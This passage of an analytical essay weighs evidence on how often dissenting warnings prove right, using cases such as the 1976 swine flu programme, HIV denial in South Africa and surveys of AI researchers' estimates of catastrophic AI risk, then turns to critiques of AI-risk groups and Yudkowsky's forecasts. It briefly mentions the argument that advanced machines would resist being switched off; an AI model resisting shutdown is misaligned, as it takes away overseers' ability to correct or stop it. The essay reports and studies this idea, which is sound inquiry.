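Nobody has shown that the risk itself has fallen. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities more than they did in 2020, and some have held models back, but companies are also building much more capable systems much faster. Invented figures illustrate how easily the groups' overall effect could change from good to bad. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI would have been 10% without the groups, and their research and warnings cut it by a fifth. If the extra competition they helped to create raised it by a quarter, the two effects would cancel (10% × 0.8 × 1.25 = 10%). If the competition raised it by only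 a tenth, the chance would be 8.8%, and if by a half, 12%. The available evidence isn't good enough to establish whether the increase was a tenth or a half.

MIRI, the oldest of the groups, does not believe it has made the world safer so far. In January 2024 it announced that research on controlling superhuman AI, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put most of its effort into persuading governments to stop anyone from building such AI.

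## Counts of how often early warnings prove right

Historians write about Leo Szilárd and the Asilomar biologists because of what happened next, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often people like them are right. To estimate that, someone has to choose which warnings to count before checking how they turned out. But nobody keeps a register of warnings, and many existing lists come from people trying to prove a point.

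### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about false negatives, in which governments had ignored early warnings of dangers that proved real. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions against dangers that turned out not to exist, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013.

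They searched the literature for phrases like "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and ended up with 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Then they checked each case against the scientific evidence, starting with international bodies such as the World Health Organization. A false positive had to meet two conditions:

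1. The authorities suspected a risk and did something about it, such as banning or restricting a product or requiring a warning label. (Ordering more research did not count.)
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Four cases met both.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
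| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The US government required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. American regulators also stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although international reviews later found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for a blight, which returned but did much less damage than the year before. The fourth case is swine flu.

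The critics who supplied most of the 88 cases wrongly included global warming, the hole in the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke in their lists of false alarms, so being on such a list is evidently poor evidence that a scare is false.

### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

The study can't show that fewer than 5% of warnings are wrong. Its cases come mostly from people who object to regulation, and nobody knows how many undisputed regulations or forgotten warnings each disputed case should represent.

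The first condition also removes most of the false alarms that matter for judging dissenting groups. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no link, and ten of the authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004. Hansen and Tickner leave the case out of their four because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for counting how often regulators overreact, but the case is still a very clear false positive from a small group whose alarm most specialists rejected. It did harm even without government restrictions, because British parents heard the alarm and vaccination rates fell.

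Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right, and regulators act on 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Only 8% of the resulting regulations are mistaken, even though 90% of the warnings were wrong. Hansen and Tickner describe several things that filter warnings in this way: agencies move slowly, affected companies challenge them, and American courts have made rule-making harder since the 1970s. A low number of needless regulations may therefore reflect how hard it is to get anything regulated, rather than how accurate the warnings are.

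The burden of proof is also uneven. A case counts as a real risk if there is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it, but it counts as a false positive only if there is good evidence of safety, which is much harder to get. At that time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, even if the critics were mostly right that it did little harm to American forests in general.

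If all 32 unresolved cases eventually proved to be needless regulation, the number of such cases would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total. That assumption is extreme, but the evidence in some of the unresolved cases has shifted toward needless regulation. In 2024, for instance, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might sort the cases differently. They are less careful when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, because they never counted false negatives by a similar rule. The Agency's first volume consisted of false negatives because its editors had looked for ignored warnings. The study supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that people who say needless regulation is common have documented surprisingly few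 examples.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the Spanish flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Flu specialists had several reasons to expect it back the following winter. As far as they knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. Epidemics also seemed to come about every eleven years, and dangerous strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years.

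David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended that the federal government buy enough vaccine for the whole country. President Ford called in the leading experts, who voted unanimously for the plan, and Congress approved $135 million with little debate. Ford later said that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

Dissenters had little effect. One member of Sencer's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this. Sencer and a few others apparently talked about it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine after an outbreak had started would take too long. In Britain, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. The scientists running the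 American programme reportedly knew of this result and went ahead.

About 40 million Americans, a fifth of the population, had the injection. The epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated people, and fewer than one in a million others. The government suspended the programme, which had cost federal, state and local agencies about $124 million. At least 4,100 lawsuits followed, and they probably cost another $100 million.

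Of the four false positives, the swine flu warning did the most harm to people, because the precaution itself caused deaths. The delay to food irradiation may have cost more money. One American estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year.

Buying the vaccine was still probably reasonable. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. If it could have prevented half, the threshold was about 4% to 7%. Specialists with several reasons to expect an epidemic would surely have put the chance higher. Starting vaccinations when there was still no sign of the virus spreading was harder to justify, since a stockpile would have kept most of the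 protection and avoided nearly all the side effects.

Swine flu is also an odd example to use against dissenting groups, because the experts in the majority raised the false alarm and the few who disagreed were right. The other three false positives don't obviously start with a dissenting group either. So we can learn something about regulators and their critics from the 88 cases, but hardly anything about how often a small group that defies the specialists is right, which is the base rate an official needs to judge such a group.

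### Scoring a Cassandra

An official who receives ten warnings can't wait forty years to see which were right. Richard Clarke, formerly the White House's chief counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, who had also worked there on national security, thought they could help. In *Warnings*, they use the name "Cassandra" for someone who correctly foresees a disaster but is ignored, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

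In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says he noticed that after a disaster, investigators often find an expert who saw it coming. So he and Eddy started with disasters and looked back for the experts who had predicted them. One of their cases is Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges at Louisiana State University and concluded that New Orleans's levees could not withstand a storm as strong as Hurricane Katrina. Another is Harry Markopolos, who went to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

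The 24 factors that Clarke and Eddy drew from these cases fall into four parts:

- *The warning.* Is the danger complicated, unprecedented, or so large that dealing with it would mean enormous changes?
- *The decision-makers.* Is anyone clearly responsible, do they understand the evidence, and do they have other plans that the warning would disrupt?
- *The person giving the warning.* Is she a recognised expert with data, who doesn't predict a new disaster every year?
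- *The critics.* Do they say what is wrong with the data, or do they dismiss the whole idea?

The user rates each part as high, medium, low or absent. It is not very clear what the result measures. Clarke told Big Think that the method begins to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little". But a review in The Washington Times (2017) describes it as a way to estimate whether decision-makers will accept a warning, and most of the questions about the danger and the decision-makers fit that description better. A warning is no more likely to be true because an official is busy or doesn't understand statistics. The questions that bear on whether it is true are those about the quality of the evidence and whether critics have an answer to it.

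In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a professional investor tried the method on the Madoff case. The reviewer scored the warning itself low, the decision-makers moderate, Markopolos high and the critics low, and so would have given the matter fairly low priority, even though the method was partly based on this case. For several other warnings, the reviewer kept arriving at "maybe". One reader's attempt is not a proper trial, and Clarke and Eddy would probably score Madoff differently. But if users disagree that much about a case whose outcome they know, they are unlikely to agree about a new one.

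The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the book lacks a comparison group. The book praises an analyst who correctly warned about Citigroup before the bank nearly collapsed in 2008. But thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and the reviewer, who invests for a living, sees too little difference between the good warnings and the bad ones. Clarke and Eddy mention failed warnings only briefly, including the predictions of mass famine in the 1970s. A fair test would have people score a mixture of old, obscure warnings without knowing which had come true.

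The book's best comparison is in its chapter on the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Many people had warned that Japan's precautions ignored evidence from a huge tsunami in 869. At least one persuaded his listeners, so one nuclear site had adequate protection. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find was that this man seemed more confident than the others, or perhaps louder. If he was Yanosuke Hirai, who insisted on a high sea wall at Onagawa, another explanation is that he was a vice president of the company building the plant.

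*Warnings* ends with seven possible future catastrophes and names Eliezer Yudkowsky as the potential Cassandra for AI. He fits Clarke's own criteria poorly. Clarke told MIT News that a Cassandra "has to be a recognized, acknowledged expert in the field" and must be data-driven. Yudkowsky had no degree and relied on an argument, whereas van Heerden had measurements and models. So either Clarke and Eddy chose him for other reasons, or the criteria are looser than Clarke makes them sound. Clarke and Eddy also claim in the chapter that nearly every expert in the field expected explosive growth in machine intelligence within seventy years, but according to Bayesian Investor, fewer than half did. Yudkowsky's inclusion is good evidence that people with White House experience had heard him by 2017, but it adds little to the evidence that he was right.

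### Why some young fields stall

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, asked the more practical question of how small intellectual movements grow. He picked cases that resembled AI risk research as it was in 2016 and for which good histories existed. This sample can't show how often young fields succeed, but unlike Clarke and Eddy, he included failures.

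Muehlhauser's most thorough study is of bioethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and students often learned the subject from textbooks by philosophers and theologians. Foundations and public funders had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million building the field. Muehlhauser thinks the newcomers succeeded largely because doctors had left the subject alone, so they had no established specialists to displace.

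The free-market economics movement that historians call neoliberalism did have an establishment to displace. It began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 and spent the next three decades developing its ideas and recruiting academics. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and the usual remedies seemed to fail, it had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser suspects the biggest reason it succeeded was that its policies suited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. A group that warns about an industry's products can't expect this kind of help.

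The two failures are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Only about 250 people had been frozen in half a century. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. Eric Drexler, who made the case for assemblers in a popular book in 1986, also warned that self-copying ones might run out of control and destroy life on Earth. The US government's nanotechnology programme, which Congress and President Bush put into law in 2003, largely left out Drexler and his idea in favour of more feasible chemistry and materials science.

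Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and got a lot of attention. This annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, who thought their own work deserved the attention more and sometimes wrongly assumed that it had brought in money. The advocates also openly dismissed these neighbouring fields, the obvious sources of recruits and funding. The scientists responded by shutting them out. According to one history, written by a cryonicist and possibly biased, cryobiologists blocked cryonicists from joining their professional society, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulators to investigate.

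This advice would be valuable to any dissenting group if we knew it was right, but Muehlhauser stresses that he is very uncertain whether any of these factors mattered. He says the fields may have stalled because their central claims were doubtful. Scientists might have ignored cryonics just as thoroughly if its advocates had been modest and polite. Separating the two explanations would require fields with sound ideas and rude advocates, or doubtful ideas and polite ones, and he doesn't have enough such cases.

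### Small teams and disruptive papers

People who think small groups see further sometimes cite a much larger count. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published a study in *Nature* of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to know whether small teams produce a different kind of work from large ones, and measured how far each item replaced what came before it. For papers, the measure is

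D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite it alone, 40 cite it together with its sources, and 100 cite only the sources, then D is 20/200, or 0.1. A score near 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a fresh start. A score near −1 means that they treat it as a continuation of earlier work.

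Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams and lone authors more often produced work that others cited instead of the earlier work it built on. Much of the difference remained when Wu and his colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, so unusual people's preference for working alone doesn't fully explain it.

This finding fits the idea that a few people can redirect a field, and it gives some reason to expect unfamiliar ideas from small groups. It gives no reason to expect those ideas to be true, because D only records whom later authors cite. One of the study's examples of a very low score is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier. The experiment worked, and its leader shared a Nobel Prize for it. A fraudulent paper could score close to 1 if many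 people cited it to refute it and ignored the sources it relied on. Small teams are also not the same as dissenting groups, since most papers by two or three authors don't dispute an accepted view.

### The dissenters a president believed

The denial that HIV causes AIDS is the clearest case of a few dissenters changing the fate of very large numbers of people, and one of the worst. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He later blamed the disease on recreational drugs and on AZT, one of the medicines used to treat it. Hardly any AIDS specialists agreed, and by 1996 combinations of drugs that attack HIV were keeping patients alive, which would be very hard to explain if he were right.

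Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999 and took an interest in these arguments. The next year he set up an advisory panel on AIDS and gave roughly half of its places to Duesberg and other dissenters. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV had been conclusively shown to cause AIDS, but Mbeki was not persuaded. In a letter to other world leaders, he compared the pressure to shun the dissenters with apartheid's treatment of its opponents. His government restricted nevirapine, a cheap drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, until the Constitutional Court ordered it to lift the restrictions in 2002. The government began public treatment for adults only in 2004.

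Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the cost of the delay in 2008. Their method has three steps:

1. They assumed that South Africa could have treated 5% of the people who needed the drugs in 2000 and gradually increased this to 50% by 2005.
2. They subtracted the share it actually treated, which had reached only about 23% by 2005.
3. They multiplied the number of people who missed treatment by the average benefit of treatment, 6.7 years of life.

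The result was more than 330,000 lives lost, or about 2.2 million years of life. The people counted in this figure died several years earlier than they would have with treatment. A similar calculation for nevirapine gave 35,000 babies born with HIV.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the first step, because halving the gap between feasible and actual treatment would halve the result. The assumption seems modest, since Botswana and Namibia, which were also badly affected, were treating 85% and 71% of those in need by 2005. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead used the Western Cape for comparison, a South African province that provided the drugs in defiance of national policy. She estimated that the whole country could have avoided about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by doing the same. The two estimates cover different years but are similar in scale.

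Both are estimates of how many people died because of the policy. Duesberg and his allies are responsible for only some of those deaths, because Mbeki had other reasons to hesitate. The drugs were extremely expensive in 2000, he distrusted the companies that sold them, and he thought much Western talk about AIDS in Africa was racist. Without the dissenters he might still have delayed for a year or two. But if they were responsible for just a tenth of the deaths, that would be 33,000 people, a larger effect than anyone can demonstrate for most groups whose warnings were right.

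Duesberg needed to persuade only one president, Mbeki, rather than his whole profession. Clarke and Eddy's questions about the person giving the warning might not have helped Mbeki much either, since Duesberg was confident and a recognised expert on this type of virus. Mbeki seems to have been attracted partly by the idea of a brave scientist persecuted by the establishment.

### Doubt for hire

Dissenters who deny a danger can also do harm by persuading people that the question is still open. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few physicists did this in one dispute after another. From 1979, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds give away $45 million for medical research, some of which the industry hoped to use in its defence. In 1984 he, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg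 founded the George C. Marshall Institute, at first to defend President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The institute later cast doubt on global warming. Another physicist, Fred Singer, disputed the evidence on ozone, second-hand smoke and climate.

None of the physicists was a leading specialist in most of these subjects. Oreskes and Conway think the main motive was political, because the physicists had spent the Cold War opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Biddle and Leuschner's account of how dissent damages inquiry best fits this kind of dissent. A tobacco executive had summed up the method in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that other companies also recruited well-known scientists to dispute risks, and they suspect that this is one reason why critics' lists of false alarms include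 so many warnings that were true.

It is hard to say how much difference these few people made. Tobacco companies began funding doubt in the 1950s, long before Seitz was involved, and would have carried on without him. On climate, the physicists had better access to government. In 1989 the Marshall Institute produced a report suggesting that the sun was behind much of the recent warming, and its founders briefed the White House. But American politicians had many other reasons to avoid expensive limits on fossil fuels, and the oil industry could have found other scientists. The history itself is also disputed by Nierenberg's son and two co-authors, who argue that Oreskes misrepresented an important 1983 climate report from a committee Nierenberg chaired.

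Still, together with AIDS denial, these cases are good evidence that a handful of dissenters can have large effects, though weaker evidence that people who warn of a catastrophe can have equally large ones. Mbeki only had to withhold drugs, American governments only had to delay regulation, as governments tend to do anyway, and parents worried about MMR only had to skip an appointment. Someone who wants a government to refit its bombs or restrict a profitable technology is asking for much more.

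Disputing the science doesn't always prevent regulation. Singer and others kept disputing the ozone findings into the 1990s, but governments had agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 and tightened the limits several times afterwards. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and was developing substitutes it could sell instead.

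## Surveys of how far AI researchers share the concern

A group is no longer dissenting once enough specialists share its view. Whether this has happened to the AI-risk groups depends on what ordinary AI researchers believe. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of four surveys of their views since 2016. Katja Grace, who also wrote the studies of Szilárd and Asilomar, leads the project.

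### Four rounds

AI Impacts sends its surveys to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In its main question about catastrophe, it asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 survey had a looser question, about the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

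| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 (December) | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The last round of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

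The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until about half of them say 10% or more, and then jump to 10%. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half had already said 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who were asked the main question in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so there is hardly a consensus for anyone to dissent from.

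There is no good earlier figure to compare with the 5%, so it is hard to say whether MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute deserve credit for it. Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of them came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. It adds that the conference group was the most likely to reply and typically expected human-level AI sooner than the others did.

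The median then did not change for seven years, through the release of ChatGPT and Hinton's departure from Google. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 to 2047. They apparently came to expect such machines much sooner without coming to see them as more dangerous.

### Soft numbers

Small changes in wording greatly change the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. In the 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2098 for automating every occupation.

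Other surveys add to the doubt. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey in which researchers were notably optimistic about how human-level AI would affect society. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that that survey's median estimate for the chance of a similar bad outcome was 2%. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi complains that the 2023 answers contradict each other. He thinks it makes no sense that respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after they could outdo humans at everything.

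AI Impacts doesn't claim much precision for its survey results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), its report on the 2023 survey, warns that the respondents are experts on AI but are not known to be good at forecasting. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their guesses are still worth having. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true. Governments also can't avoid guessing, since any policy on AI depends on some view of the future.

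This seems right but incomplete. The difference between 5% and 10% is a poor basis for policy, but even the 2019 figure of 2% is several times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction in the persuasion tournament.

### Who replies

If worried researchers are likelier to answer, the surveys exaggerate how common worry is. Paul Christiano worked through an example in the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose that people who put the risk at 10% or more are r times as likely to reply as everyone else, and that they make up a share s of the replies. Their true share is then

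s / (s + r(1 − s)).

About 40% of respondents were in this group in 2023. If they were three times as likely to reply as others, their true share was about 18%. The same correction would lower the 2024 figure from 51% to 26%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the survey was presented as being about progress in AI and most people had no reason to connect that with extinction.

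AI Impacts gives several more reasons to doubt a large bias. It paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, respondents who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

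That last result is good evidence against the charge that worried people were more likely to answer the survey, but it also casts doubt on the 5% figure. If people who can barely remember thinking about a danger give the same median as everyone else, the figure may reflect a habit of saying "5%" for unlikely things more than anyone's knowledge of AI. The evidence also comes from the 2023 data, and the lower response rate in 2024 leaves more room for bias.

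Some of the researchers missing from the surveys share the concern. In 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

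In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities in its surveys. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

In June and July 2024, researchers invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints to take a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to write down the one thing that worried them most, and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

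| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The 3.4% partly reflects how the team drew its categories. Someone who worries that people will lose control of AI might belong under "alignment and control", or under one of the smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. All five categories together come to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could go into up to three of them.

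The team reports a response rate of 7.6% for this survey, but that counts everyone who started it. The responses it analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts criticises the study for its low response rate, for describing no efforts to reduce the resulting bias, and for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. The preprint authors were also a broader group, including social scientists who study AI and people who only apply it in other sciences.

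### How both can be true

The two results would be compatible even if both samples were perfect, because a question about respondents' single greatest worry doesn't record their other worries. For example, only 7.1% of O'Donovan's respondents named jobs, but that doesn't mean the other 92.9% think AI won't affect jobs.

The order of worries was the same in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, where researchers were asked about them directly. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So nearly half of these researchers were seriously concerned about the danger that MIRI has written about for two decades, but many of them would presumably have written "deepfakes" if they could give only one answer.

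Experts' top worries don't follow severity very closely either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among these concerns but twentieth when specialists in each risk rated severity.

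Still, one might expect somebody who really believes there is a 10% chance of losing everything to mention it first. Some may think the danger is decades away, or that they can do nothing about it. Or they might not stand by their 10% if anything depended on it. Disbelief in very capable AI explains only part of the gap, because 51% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

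The AI-risk groups therefore seem to differ from other researchers less over how likely a catastrophe is than over how much attention they should give it. Views on policy are mixed. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current speed.

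### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

MIRI's supporters might say that researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments. Severin Field tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

Field asked them how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for the third step in Bostrom's argument, about machines resisting being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (−0.23).

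Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated, and familiarity with the "AI alignment problem", a much better-known term, makes hardly any difference.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's sample makes this more likely because it included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship programme as Field. They knew the vocabulary and were much more concerned than the rest. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

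Field randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, which is a better way to separate the two explanations. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading doesn't give someone real knowledge of a subject. But the sceptics in the persuasion tournament's follow-up, who studied the arguments at length, hardly changed their minds either. Ignorance probably explains some researchers' lack of concern, though not that of the best-informed sceptics.

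Field's respondents were less dismissive of catastrophic risks than their unfamiliarity suggests. While 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Some must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### The remaining gap

In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who let them publish their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The comparable figures for AI researchers in December 2024 were lower, at 10% and 18%, even though their question set no deadline.

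But a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more, so a typical leader at the summit would not have been unusual among them. MIRI would still be unusual, and so would Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero, which by the usual definition now makes him a dissenter in the other direction.

The public seems not to have noticed how ordinary some of these numbers are. When Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% in September 2026, the headline of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) treated it as startling. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey had given at least that much 21 months earlier. (Hubinger's claim was still the stronger one, because he meant extinction alone, and within a decade.)

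All the large surveys of AI researchers predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026, and newer polls are too weak to make up for this. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) put the share who favoured slowing or stopping such development at more than half, which shows how much the reported share can depend on which answers a journalist combines.

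Nearly 40% of the poll's respondents wanted slower progress, compared with 34% in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, but the difference could easily reflect no change in opinion. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. This sample was probably not random, and people could qualify by contributing to a preprint that no other specialist had reviewed. The poll also took place a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when worried researchers had an unusually strong reason to respond.

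## Studies of error, insularity and self-importance among AI-risk groups

Someone who cannot judge whether the risk is closer to 5% or 25% can still examine the people who give the higher figure: how accurate their earlier forecasts were, whose criticism they take seriously, and how important they believe they are. Most critics who have examined the AI-risk groups in this way judged them unfavorably. Their findings cannot show whether AI is dangerous, but they affect how much an outsider should trust the groups' claims.

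### Yudkowsky's old forecasts

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI smarter than people, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said he thought such an AI would most likely come from a few programmers who had some deep insights and wrote a self-improving program in their basement. Soon afterwards, the program would be able to transform the world.

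*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists these among several cases in which Yudkowsky seemed far too sure of dramatic claims. Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He worried that newcomers were taking Yudkowsky's word for it that everyone was almost certain to die.

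Events have favoured Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. He thought that computing power and stored knowledge would matter more than a clever insight, and today's best models need enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson also praised Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer, but it now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky's idea that AI would speed up its own improvement has fared better. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate is some evidence for this, although Anthropic uses far more computers than the basement project Yudkowsky imagined.

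Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999. His defenders say that holding the nanotechnology forecast against him is like marking down an adult for a silly school essay. They add that he called the 2001 date "only a guess" and has long disowned what he wrote in those years. Garfinkel answers that few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and found an institute to deal with it. He also argues that the old prediction closely resembles the current one.

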